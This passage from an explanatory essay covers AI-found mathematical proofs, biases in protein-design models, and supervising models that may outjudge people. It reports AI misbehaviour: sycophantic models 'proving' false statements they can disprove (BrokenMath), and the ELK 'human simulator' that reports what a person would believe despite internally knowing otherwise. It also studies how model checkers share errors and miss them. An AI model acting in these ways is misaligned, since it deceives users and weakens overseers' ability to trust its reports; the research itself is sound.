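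These results don't show that expert consensus in this field is usually wrong. One of Gasarch's four favourite hardness assumptions, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. One in four is also a poor estimate of how often experts are right, because it counts only assumptions that someone has settled. Gasarch now suggests conjecturing that no algorithm for 3SUM can beat an exponent of 1.5, and jokes that the conjecture will last until AI finds one.

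### The disputed route to Navier–Stokes

Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe how the model came to work on their problem and what it did. For some other 2026 results, how they were obtained is disputed or hard to reconstruct.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. One version of the problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups driven by rougher forces. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a private capacity, used several language models to extend this work to smooth forces for the related Euler equations. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a blow-up for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force.

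Buckmaster says that almost nobody else was taking this route, and that OpenAI staff acknowledged sending their first prompt after hearing about the pair's progress. The staff first said that the model had simply received the problem statement, but Buckmaster says it later emerged that a team had worked on the problem and had given the model easier problems first. He does not claim to know whether OpenAI used the pair's data. OpenAI denies having seen their work and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in September 2026.

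The proof is correct whichever side of the dispute is right. But the dispute matters for judging what the model did alone, because a hint about which version to attack can remove most of the search. Dated records of the prompts and training data would help settle it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on November 20.

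The human contribution is easier to identify in recent work on elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. A curve's rank measures how many independent points with rational coordinates it has. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had found new curves that raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a search technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

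### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day as the Navier–Stokes announcement, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives a full answer to Buzzard's four questions. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the library's version of the theorem. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two whose reliability has been formally proved.

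The work on the Riemann Hypothesis involved much more human guidance than the 3SUM session. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting by Quanta Magazine that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told the magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gives Alpöge's account of steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

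It is hard to divide the credit more finely, partly because people do not yet understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written with the help of three AI systems, lists the published results that the Lean code uses. But it reduces the central inequality to thirteen statements whose proofs it leaves to the code. Until someone explains those proofs in ordinary mathematical terms, nobody can say with much confidence which ideas are new and which are old ones in an unfamiliar form.

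### Starting from human problems or from axioms

All the models behind these results had learned from human mathematics. Comparing them with a system trained without it would help show what that learning contributes.

DeepMind's AlphaProof started from human text, code and formal proofs. For reinforcement learning, another network translated about a million human-written problems into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and trained on each proof that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and together they reached a silver-medal score. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean, some solutions took days, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

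*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that begins with only the axioms of a subject. It writes its own conjectures, under rules that guarantee they are well formed, and searches for proofs. It then learns to prefer conjectures that are difficult but that it can still prove. Early on, nearly every search fails, so the agent takes what a failed search did prove along the way and learns from it as if it had been the goal.

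Poesia and colleagues tested the agent on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. It learned to pose and prove harder conjectures, and it got better at proving theorems written by people, though it had not trained on them. But these theorems were elementary, far easier than Olympiad problems. The researchers also chose the axioms and the formal language. And a conjecture can be hard to prove without being interesting.

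Training on checked proofs cannot teach AlphaProof or Poesia and colleagues' agent to accept a false theorem. A badly translated problem does little damage, because its proof is still valid for the problem as translated. But human data can pass on a habit of favouring certain methods. AlphaProof trained on the kinds of problem that people like to set, so it might neglect methods those problems rarely need. Comparing the two systems cannot show whether it does, because they also differ in size, subject and amount of training.

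### "Proofs" of false statements

Language models usually write ordinary mathematical prose, which no checker has approved. There they can still argue convincingly for something false.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested this with 501 false statements based on problems from 2025 competitions. One original problem asked for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. A language model wrote the alterations using the official solutions, and a former Olympiad medallist refined or discarded them. The table shows how often models claimed to have proved the false statement. The last two columns split the proof problems by whether the model could solve the original, true version.

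| Model | All problems | Proof problems, original solved | Proof problems, original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.9% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

Models did worse on problems they could not solve, but lack of ability does not fully explain the failures. Qwen3-4B, a small model that claimed to prove false statements 55.5% of the time, disproved the vast majority of the same statements when the researchers asked it to. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief.

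Human data could have caused this sycophancy in at least two ways. In textbooks and competitions, a statement that follows the words "prove that" is nearly always true, so a model that imitates such text would learn to assume it is true. Human raters may also prefer a persuasive proof to an admission of failure. Petrov and colleagues found that further training on selected examples reduced the sycophancy without eliminating it. But they did not give the false statements to people or compare models trained with and without human data, so their results don't show whether people make the same errors or whether human data caused the models' errors.

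Newer models do much better. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) run BrokenArXiv, a test drawn from recent research papers. At first they altered true results, as in BrokenMath. Since August 2026 they have used only earlier claims that a new paper refutes, such as disproved conjectures. On the August set, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model tested, sometimes did.

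The fall from 28.5% to zero probably overstates the progress. BrokenArXiv prompts a model to "try to prove" a statement, which makes failure easier to report, and lets the model run calculations. A model also avoids a false claim by admitting that it found no proof, so a score of zero does not mean GPT-6.1 Sol recognised every statement as false.

Disproved conjectures are useful for testing whether a model inherited human beliefs, because experts had expected some of them to be true. Researchers could ask a model to prove those conjectures, along with equally difficult false statements on which nobody had expressed a view. If the model claimed proofs of the conjectures more often, human opinion would be a likely reason.

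## Human choices and laboratory tests in protein design

To find out whether a new protein works, somebody has to make it and test it. Proteins have no equivalent of a proof checker, which can certify a theorem from the text of its proof alone.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and their order is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure made largely of coils (helices), flat strands that line up into sheets, and loops that connect them. Many proteins work by binding, or sticking to a particular partner whose surface suits theirs. A designer might want a small protein that blocks a target in the body by binding to it, as many medicines do.

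A chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Tatsumi-Koga and Koga (2026), in *Protein engineering*, point out that life has explored only a tiny fraction of these, and that the proteins we observe are those that natural selection favoured under Earth's conditions. In a Caltech doctoral thesis, Subramanian adds that natural proteins probably also preserve elements that happened to be common when life began.

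A program that learns from natural protein sequences learns from the results of evolution. No expert chose the amino acids in them, so the data can't contain expert misjudgements as a collection of Go games can. But people chose which species to sequence, which structures to work out and which targets to pursue. Arcadia Science (2024) notes that public databases grew without any plan for sampling the diversity of life. According to *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, these databases contain too many proteins from standard laboratory species, pathogens and families that are easy to test. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the main public collection of structures, has a disproportionate share of proteins that form crystals. A model can pick up a blind spot from these choices even if every entry in the database is correct.

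### Heavily sampled species

A protein language model learns to predict amino acids much as an ordinary language model predicts words. One common type gives a sequence s of length L this likelihood, written as a logarithm:

log P(s) = Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to L

Designers often use the likelihood a model assigns to a sequence as a stand-in for fitness, meaning how well the protein does its job. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* explains that the likelier of two related sequences tends to do better in experiments. But a sequence can also be likely because the training data contained many similar ones.

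Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that these models systematically give higher likelihoods to proteins from certain species, whatever the protein. According to a summary by the research group Valence Labs, species explained between 26% and 69% of the variance in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein. Ding and Steinhardt traced much of the bias to the databases having more sequences from some species than others.

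Suppose an engineer starts with an enzyme from a hot-spring microbe and keeps any change that raises the likelihood a model assigns to it. If the training data has few such microbes and many relatives of *E. coli*, the changes will tend to make the enzyme more like the *E. coli* version, and may remove amino acids that let it survive heat. Ding and Steinhardt confirmed that this bias can harm attempts to make proteins more heat-resistant. The bias matters less for engineers working on proteins for mice or people, because the databases cover those species well.

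The model treats what people recorded most often as a guide to what is right, as with the broken-mirror superstition in TruthfulQA.

Developers can add sequences from environmental samples, give rare groups more weight in training, or correct a model's scores after training. In *From Likelihood to Fitness*, Pugh and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's scores over related sequences without retraining it. This improved predictions of the effects of mutations, and the largest models became the most accurate, although increasing model size had previously stopped helping. Averaging probably cancels errors specific to one sequence, but it would not remove a distortion that all the related sequences share.

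### Familiar folds

Other design programs generate structures instead of sequences. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, starts with randomly placed points and adjusts them step by step until they form a plausible protein backbone. It learned to do this from the PDB, so it might overproduce shapes that are common there.

Researchers measure the novelty of a design in two ways. Sequence identity is the share of positions with the same amino acid when they line the design up with a known protein. The TM-score compares structures:

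TM = max (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²), summed over matched amino acids

Here dᵢ is the distance between two matched amino acids when one structure is laid over the other, d₀ is a reference distance that grows with the length L, and the maximum is over all ways of positioning the structures. Identical structures score 1. If every matched pair were exactly d₀ apart, the score would be 0.5. Proteins that score above 0.5 usually have the same overall fold. Very different sequences can fold into the same shape, so low sequence identity does not show that a fold is new.

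*Illuminating protein space with a programmable generative model* introduced the design program Chroma and described a complex it generated, in which two of the chains had TM-scores of only 0.46 and 0.43 with their closest matches in the PDB. This is good evidence that Chroma had not memorised those chains, though a program can produce some new shapes and still neglect most of the possible ones.

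To look for neglect, researchers compare whole collections. A neural network turns each structure into a list of numbers, and the Fréchet distance compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of two such collections:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when both the averages and the covariances match. *Protein FID* (2026) used it to compare natural proteins with 467 structures from each of three programs, matched for length. The baseline was the distance for natural proteins refolded by AlphaFold 3, a structure-prediction program, without the related sequences it normally uses. Chroma came closest to natural proteins, at about 1.5 times the baseline distance, followed by RFdiffusion and then MultiFlow, at about 23 times the baseline. The generated structures were also simpler and more repetitive than natural ones.

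In *Assessing Generative Model Coverage of Protein Structures with SHAPES* (2025), Lu, Liu and colleagues found that five design models undersampled large parts of the known range of protein structures. The models favoured idealised shapes over loops and other complex features that proteins often need to function. The researchers attribute this to developers optimising for "designability", roughly how easy it is to find a sequence that should fold into a given shape. If so, the bias comes partly from what developers reward and not just from the structures in the PDB.

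A model's preference for a type of fold may not come from its training data. *Pretrained protein language models choose between sequence novelty and structural completeness* reports that sequences from the language model ProtGPT2 covered 42.3% of the 1,579 folds in a standard catalogue, with too many made only of helices. Sequences from a smaller model, ESM2-150M, covered 22.5% and were heavily skewed towards helical bundles and one other class of fold. But random sequences, which don't depend on training data, were skewed the same way, so the tools that assign folds, or the chemistry of proteins, could explain at least part of the pattern.

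All these comparisons use known proteins as the standard. A program that matched the PDB perfectly would reproduce its shortage of proteins that don't crystallise, and a program that found useful shapes missing from the PDB would score a worse distance. Newer programs, such as the Institute for Protein Design's *RFD4-Proteina*, may cover more of the range than the three in *Protein FID*.

### Search without natural examples

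The closest equivalent to training from scratch is searching for a protein that does well on a scoring function. In 1997, Mayo and colleagues completely redesigned a protein's side chains by using a computer to search for the arrangement with the lowest energy. *Top-down design of protein architectures with reinforcement learning* (Lutz et al., 2023) used tree search, as AlphaGo did, to assemble helices and loops into larger shapes that met preset goals. Such a search doesn't have to imitate natural proteins, but people still write the scoring function and choose the goals.

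The clearest comparison with human strategies comes from RNA, another chain molecule that folds. In the online game Eterna, people look for RNA sequences that fold into a given shape. Eastman, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the RNA design problem with reinforcement learning*, trained an agent on randomly generated shapes and used software to check the folds. On a standard set of 100 Eterna puzzles, the agent beat all earlier algorithms. It learned some of the advanced strategies that players had identified but not others, possibly because its training shapes never required them.

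AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human knowledge just as unevenly. Eastman and colleagues' agent did not learn everything from scratch either. *EternaBrain*, which describes a program trained on players' moves, notes that the rule for which RNA units can pair had to be hard-coded into the agent. Because software judged the folds, the results do not show how the designs would behave in a laboratory.

### Learned models as filters

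Designers now often score their proteins with models trained on natural proteins, which weakens the contrast between search and imitation. In a typical procedure, one program generates a backbone and another generates a sequence for it. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 then predicts the fold from the sequence. The design passes if the predicted fold has a high confidence score and is close to the intended shape.

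Al-Janabi, in *Deep learning improves de novo protein-binder design*, reports that adding AlphaFold2 or a similar predictor as a filter to an energy-based method made designs nearly ten times as likely to bind. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) uses AlphaFold2's network to generate the designs, with laboratory success rates between 10% and 100%.

But a learned scorer can be wrong, and a search for high scores may find its errors. *A probabilistic view of protein stability, conformational specificity, and design* describes sequences that a model confidently predicted would fold but that turned out to be insoluble. The model's predictions were unreliable for these sequences, which were unlike natural proteins. The cyclic attack exploited KataGo's network in much the same way.

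A filter can also reject good designs. Suppose a hypothetical search has a million candidates, of which 200 would bind. The filter passes half of the binders and rejects 99.9% of the non-binders. About 1,100 designs then go to the laboratory, where only 9% bind. The other 100 binders are among nearly a million rejects, so testing a few hundred rejects at random would almost certainly find none of them.

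Real failure rates are similar:

| Designs | Targets | Tested | Bound | No binding found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection from earlier work | 13 | 3,532 | 391 | 89% |
| Anthropic's Claude, using specialised models | 15 | 1,320 | 354 | 73% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2, with help from specialised models | 5 | 322 | 35 | 89% |

The first row is a dataset that Anthropic used to test filters. It comes from *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath and colleagues, 2025), which gathered 3,766 tested designs. People's designs often fail too. Players of the online game Foldit made more than ten million protein models. The developers tested 146 top designs, and 56 folded well, according to *Recent advances in de novo protein design*.

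Combining scorers can catch more failures. Anthropic reports that two structure predictors together filtered the collection in the first row better than existing methods. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* (2026) reanalysed more than 12,000 designs from two competitions and found that sequence features, measured by models trained on natural proteins, were linked to success in ways structural scores missed. But structure predictors are trained largely on the PDB, so two of them may still reject the same good design.

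### GPT-6 and Claude

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a model designing a protein to bind to a target called IL-7Rα first proposed ways the two might fit together, then wrote code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids.

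In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to bind five human targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that specialised models then chose the amino acid sequences (SolubleMPNN) and filtered the candidates (Boltz-2 and ESMFold2). OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

GPT-6.2 could not easily have replaced the filters. OpenAI's best internal model averaged a TM-score of 0.38 when predicting whole structures from sequences, compared with 0.93 for ESMFold2. The laboratory test therefore measures the whole procedure and cannot show how much of the success came from GPT-6.2's shapes. One could test that by replacing only those shapes with RFdiffusion's and keeping the sequence model, filters and assay the same.

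凤凰网 compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original RFdiffusion paper. The comparison is weak evidence about which is better, because targets vary so much in difficulty that a different choice of targets could easily produce a larger gap. Of GPT-6.2's 35 successes, 18 were against IL-17A and only one was against TrkA. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each, the success rates were 28% and under 2%.

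The same applies to Claude's higher rate. In *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026), Claude ran existing design models and structure predictors instead of designing the shapes itself. Two outside laboratories tested the results and found binders for 14 of the 15 targets. This is strong evidence that Claude can run a design project, but GPT-6.2 was tested on a different ability and a different set of targets. *ProtDBench* finds the same problem across the field, where studies use different filters, cut-offs and definitions of success.

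Even within OpenAI's study, the rates depend on the task. When GPT-6 wrote new sequences for known structures, its designs bound their targets 85% of the time for one protein and 62% for another. These tasks are easier because the model starts with a shape that already works.

The MotifBench benchmark allows a fairer comparison because every program has to build proteins around the same structural features. OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. But these scores come from computer evaluations, which could be wrong. OpenAI also notes that some of its benchmark results may partly reflect memorised structures.

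### Designs that nobody tested

A well-run binding assay can establish whether a design binds its target under the test conditions, regardless of whether experts expected it to work or a model had memorised something like it. A negative result is less clear, because the protein may have failed to form properly or the assay may have missed weak binding. A test can also produce no usable measurement, as happened with 120 designs in Anthropic's study when a sixteenth target clumped together.

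Binding is also only part of what a medicine needs. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no figures on how tightly its proteins bind, how well they work or whether they are toxic. Selecting only for binding could miss designs that bind less tightly but work better.

Assays cannot detect better designs that the program never proposed or the filter discarded. Like Go moves that a search never tries, these designs produce no failures to learn from. A program that proposes only familiar folds could have a success rate of 100% and still miss every good design with an unfamiliar fold.

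Researchers could look for some of these designs. To check a filter, they could make designs that it rejects but that a scorer trained on different data rates highly. To check the effect of human sampling, they could train one copy of a design program on the usual database and another on a version that gives more weight to neglected species or folds. One laboratory would then test the same number of designs from each copy for the same targets. If the second copy found binders with shapes that the first never produced, the usual data had probably kept the first from finding them. If it found none, such binders might not exist, or both copies might have missed them.

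## Supervising models that may judge better than people

Game results, proof checkers and laboratory assays can show that a model is right when experts think it is wrong. Many decisions have no such check, or have one that takes years. Nobody can quickly tell whether a research plan is worth following, or whether a million lines of code do only what the user wanted. People who supervise a model on these tasks have little but their own judgement to compare its output with.

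Suppose a model and its supervisor answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 100. The model is right on 60 of those and the supervisor on 40, but the supervisor doesn't know this. If the supervisor marks every disagreement as an error, training will push the model away from 60 correct answers, including any where it escaped a human blind spot. If the supervisor always defers to the model, training will reinforce 40 mistakes. Deferring to AlphaGo on move 37 would have been wise, but anyone who deferred to KataGo about its rings of stones would have lost those stones. Neither rule helps with questions that both get wrong, because those produce no disagreement.

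### Reporting what a person would believe

A model can also give the human answer after working out a better one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows it. The system's internal calculations may register the theft, but the system may still answer as a person looking at the picture would, that the diamond is safe.

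Suppose people train this system to answer questions by marking its answers right or wrong. It could get good marks by reporting what its own calculations imply, or by predicting what a person who saw the picture would believe. Both methods give the same answers whenever the person judges correctly, so those examples cannot train the system to use the first method rather than the second. When the person is mistaken, predicting their belief gets the better mark. Christiano and colleagues call a system that answers by predicting what a person would believe a human simulator.

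Measures of overlap such as error consistency would count a human simulator's wrong answers as shared errors, even though the simulator had the information to avoid them. Some language models already behave a little like this. When asked for a proof, Qwen3-4B often claimed to prove false statements, but it could disprove most of them when asked to. Starting with training on human text may make the problem worse, because it makes a model good at predicting what people will say.

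### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023 researchers had no broadly superhuman model with which to test this worry. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used an analogy in which a small model supervised a large one. The OpenAI team trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what the student might achieve. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap the student recovered:

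share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest.

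| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Gap recovered with the best changes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, using a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, rarely above 20% | 30% to 40% |

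Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. Burns and colleagues argue that the student already has most of the ability from pre-training, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. But results were weakest on the task closest to how developers supervise chatbots, in which a model learns to predict human preferences and then rewards another model. The 30% to 40% there also depended on using correct answers to decide when to stop training, which a real supervisor could not do.

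The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can only happen if they shared some of its mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the faulty labels more closely. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap.

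To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. In effect, the term favors the student's answers over the labels when they disagree, which helped because these students were much more capable than their supervisors. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, and the method gives a supervisor no way to tell whether a student is capable enough to benefit.

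Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for human supervisors, because pre-training teaches language models to predict what people say, but it had not taught these students to predict a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the students' training text probably included examples of people doing similar tasks well. A superhuman model would have no superhuman examples to learn from, so its best judgements might be harder to draw out.

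Later work looked at what makes the gain larger. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the procedure with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the supervisor's, presumably because the two models had learned different things. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one type of task and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Disagreement would then measure improvement directly, but it would be hard to confirm that the assumptions hold without knowing the correct answers. The paper also finds that the supervisor's own quality limits the student, and that training too long on the supervisor's labels harms the student's performance.

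### Doctors' grades and patients' pain

Sometimes a supervisor can avoid the problem by choosing a different label. Doctors commonly grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients on average, and most of this difference remains among patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, or from damage visible on the X-ray that the grades leave out.

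Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a neural network to predict the pain each patient reported from the X-ray alone. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain each severity score could account for:

| Severity score | Share of the racial gap in pain accounted for |
|---|---|
| Doctors' standard grade | 9% |
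| Network trained on patients' reports | 43% |

So the X-rays contained information about pain that the standard grades missed. If the researchers had trained the network to reproduce the grades, training would have penalized it whenever that information led it to a different grade. It could have matched the doctors almost perfectly and kept their blind spot.

A pain report is a human judgement, but it concerns something the patient feels and the doctor can only infer. It resembles Silver and Sutton's example of asking the person who ate the cake instead of an expert who read the recipe. It cannot verify joint damage, since sleep, mood and other illnesses also affect pain, and more than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. The method also requires an outcome observable soon enough to train on.

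### Models checking models

Where no such outcome exists, developers often ask one language model to check another. The checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Goel and colleagues measured similarity between models with a version of kappa that counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to questions with known solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

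One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B's 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A developer who relied on this judge would have picked the worse model.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that Kim's team found pairs of models giving the same wrong answer to 9.2% of the questions in one collection of benchmarks and 17.7% in another. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. Two excellent models will both give the right answer to a question and be marked wrong if the official answer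 is mistaken, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models make fewer real ones.

Gorbett and colleagues studied the error that matters most when one model checks another, which they call false agreement. It occurs when both models accept the same false claim, so nothing alerts the supervisor. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

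FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%, so disagreement would expose only about half of the better model's errors. At worst, the weaker model would accept all of the 5% that the better model accepts, and disagreement would expose none of them.

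Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. They asked the models whether each claim was true and also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers as input instead of its answer. One kind, the mass-mean probe, compares those numbers with their averages for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

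Developers often assume that a checker from a different family will catch more errors. Mixing families did lower the correlation, but it made little difference to false agreement:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

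The benefit is so small because correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement, and mixing families removes only part of that half. A less accurate partner can also cancel the gain by raising the formula's first term. This seems to have happened with the logistic probes, because two families each had only one model, which was less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. When the researchers left those families out, the logistic figures for same-family and mixed pairs were both 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair's overlap than to rely on the models having different makers.

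Probes might also detect information that a model does not express, which bears on the worry about human simulators. At matched rates of accepting claims, false agreement fell from 13.3% with the models' answers to 9.1% with mass-mean probes. The fall was largest on TruthfulQA, the test built around human misconceptions, from 21.0% to 10.2%. This fits the idea that models can have internal evidence against a misconception they accept. But the comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on correct labels and gave the models no such help in answering. Nearly all the improvement came from greater accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers, so reading a model's internals did not provide an independent check.

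These results come from single-word verdicts on fixed claims, with the models' reasoning switched off. Models that reason at length, or that check each other's writing, could share more or fewer errors.

### Consistency checks

When two answers contradict each other, a supervisor can sometimes tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing superhuman systems this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. For example, a chess program's value for the player to move should stay the same when the position is mirrored and the colours are swapped. The probabilities a forecaster gives to an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Fluri and colleagues found violations in the chess program Leela, although it plays far better than any person.

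Gorbett and colleagues extended the idea to pairs of models. They gave each model both a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, and a supervisor can count these cases without knowing any arithmetic. The researchers call the rate of these cases the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

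Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each made up of one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. False agreement is then 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both do this, their agreement looks exactly like agreement on a correct answer.

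The researchers prove that further analysis of the unlabelled verdicts cannot reveal how many of these consistent errors there are, because swapping which claim in a pair is true would turn a shared error into a correct agreement without changing any verdict. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what the models' answers jointly accepted was false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, but the floor could certify only 2% to 11%.

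A consistency check can miss blind spots because they are often consistent. If KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, it will probably misjudge the mirror image in the same way and pass the test. The backgammon experts who all played an opening 5-2 the same way would have passed too. The check is least useful for the most consistent models, which rarely contradict themselves. Training a model to be consistent could even make a supervisor's job harder, by removing the contradictions that reveal errors without correcting the errors.

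Supervisors can still do better than checking claims at random. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how uncertain the less confident probe was. About 23% of the least certain tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both accepted. This ranking helps find errors made with low confidence, but a model can also be confident and wrong, as KataGo was when it rated its chance of winning above 99% while it was losing its ring.

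### Expert labels for research judgement

The remaining option is to collect the best human judgements available and measure how well a model matches them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research proposals, where no quick test can show which of two projects would be more valuable. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

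Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of people outside that researcher's discussion pair. Agreement was 53% before discussion, barely above chance, and 68% afterwards among judgements that the researcher called strongly confident. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about whether a technique would work, or from giving different weights to importance, novelty and practicality.

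For the final test, the team kept only judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. By combining scores from researchers who had often rated only one of the two proposals, the team estimated that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%.

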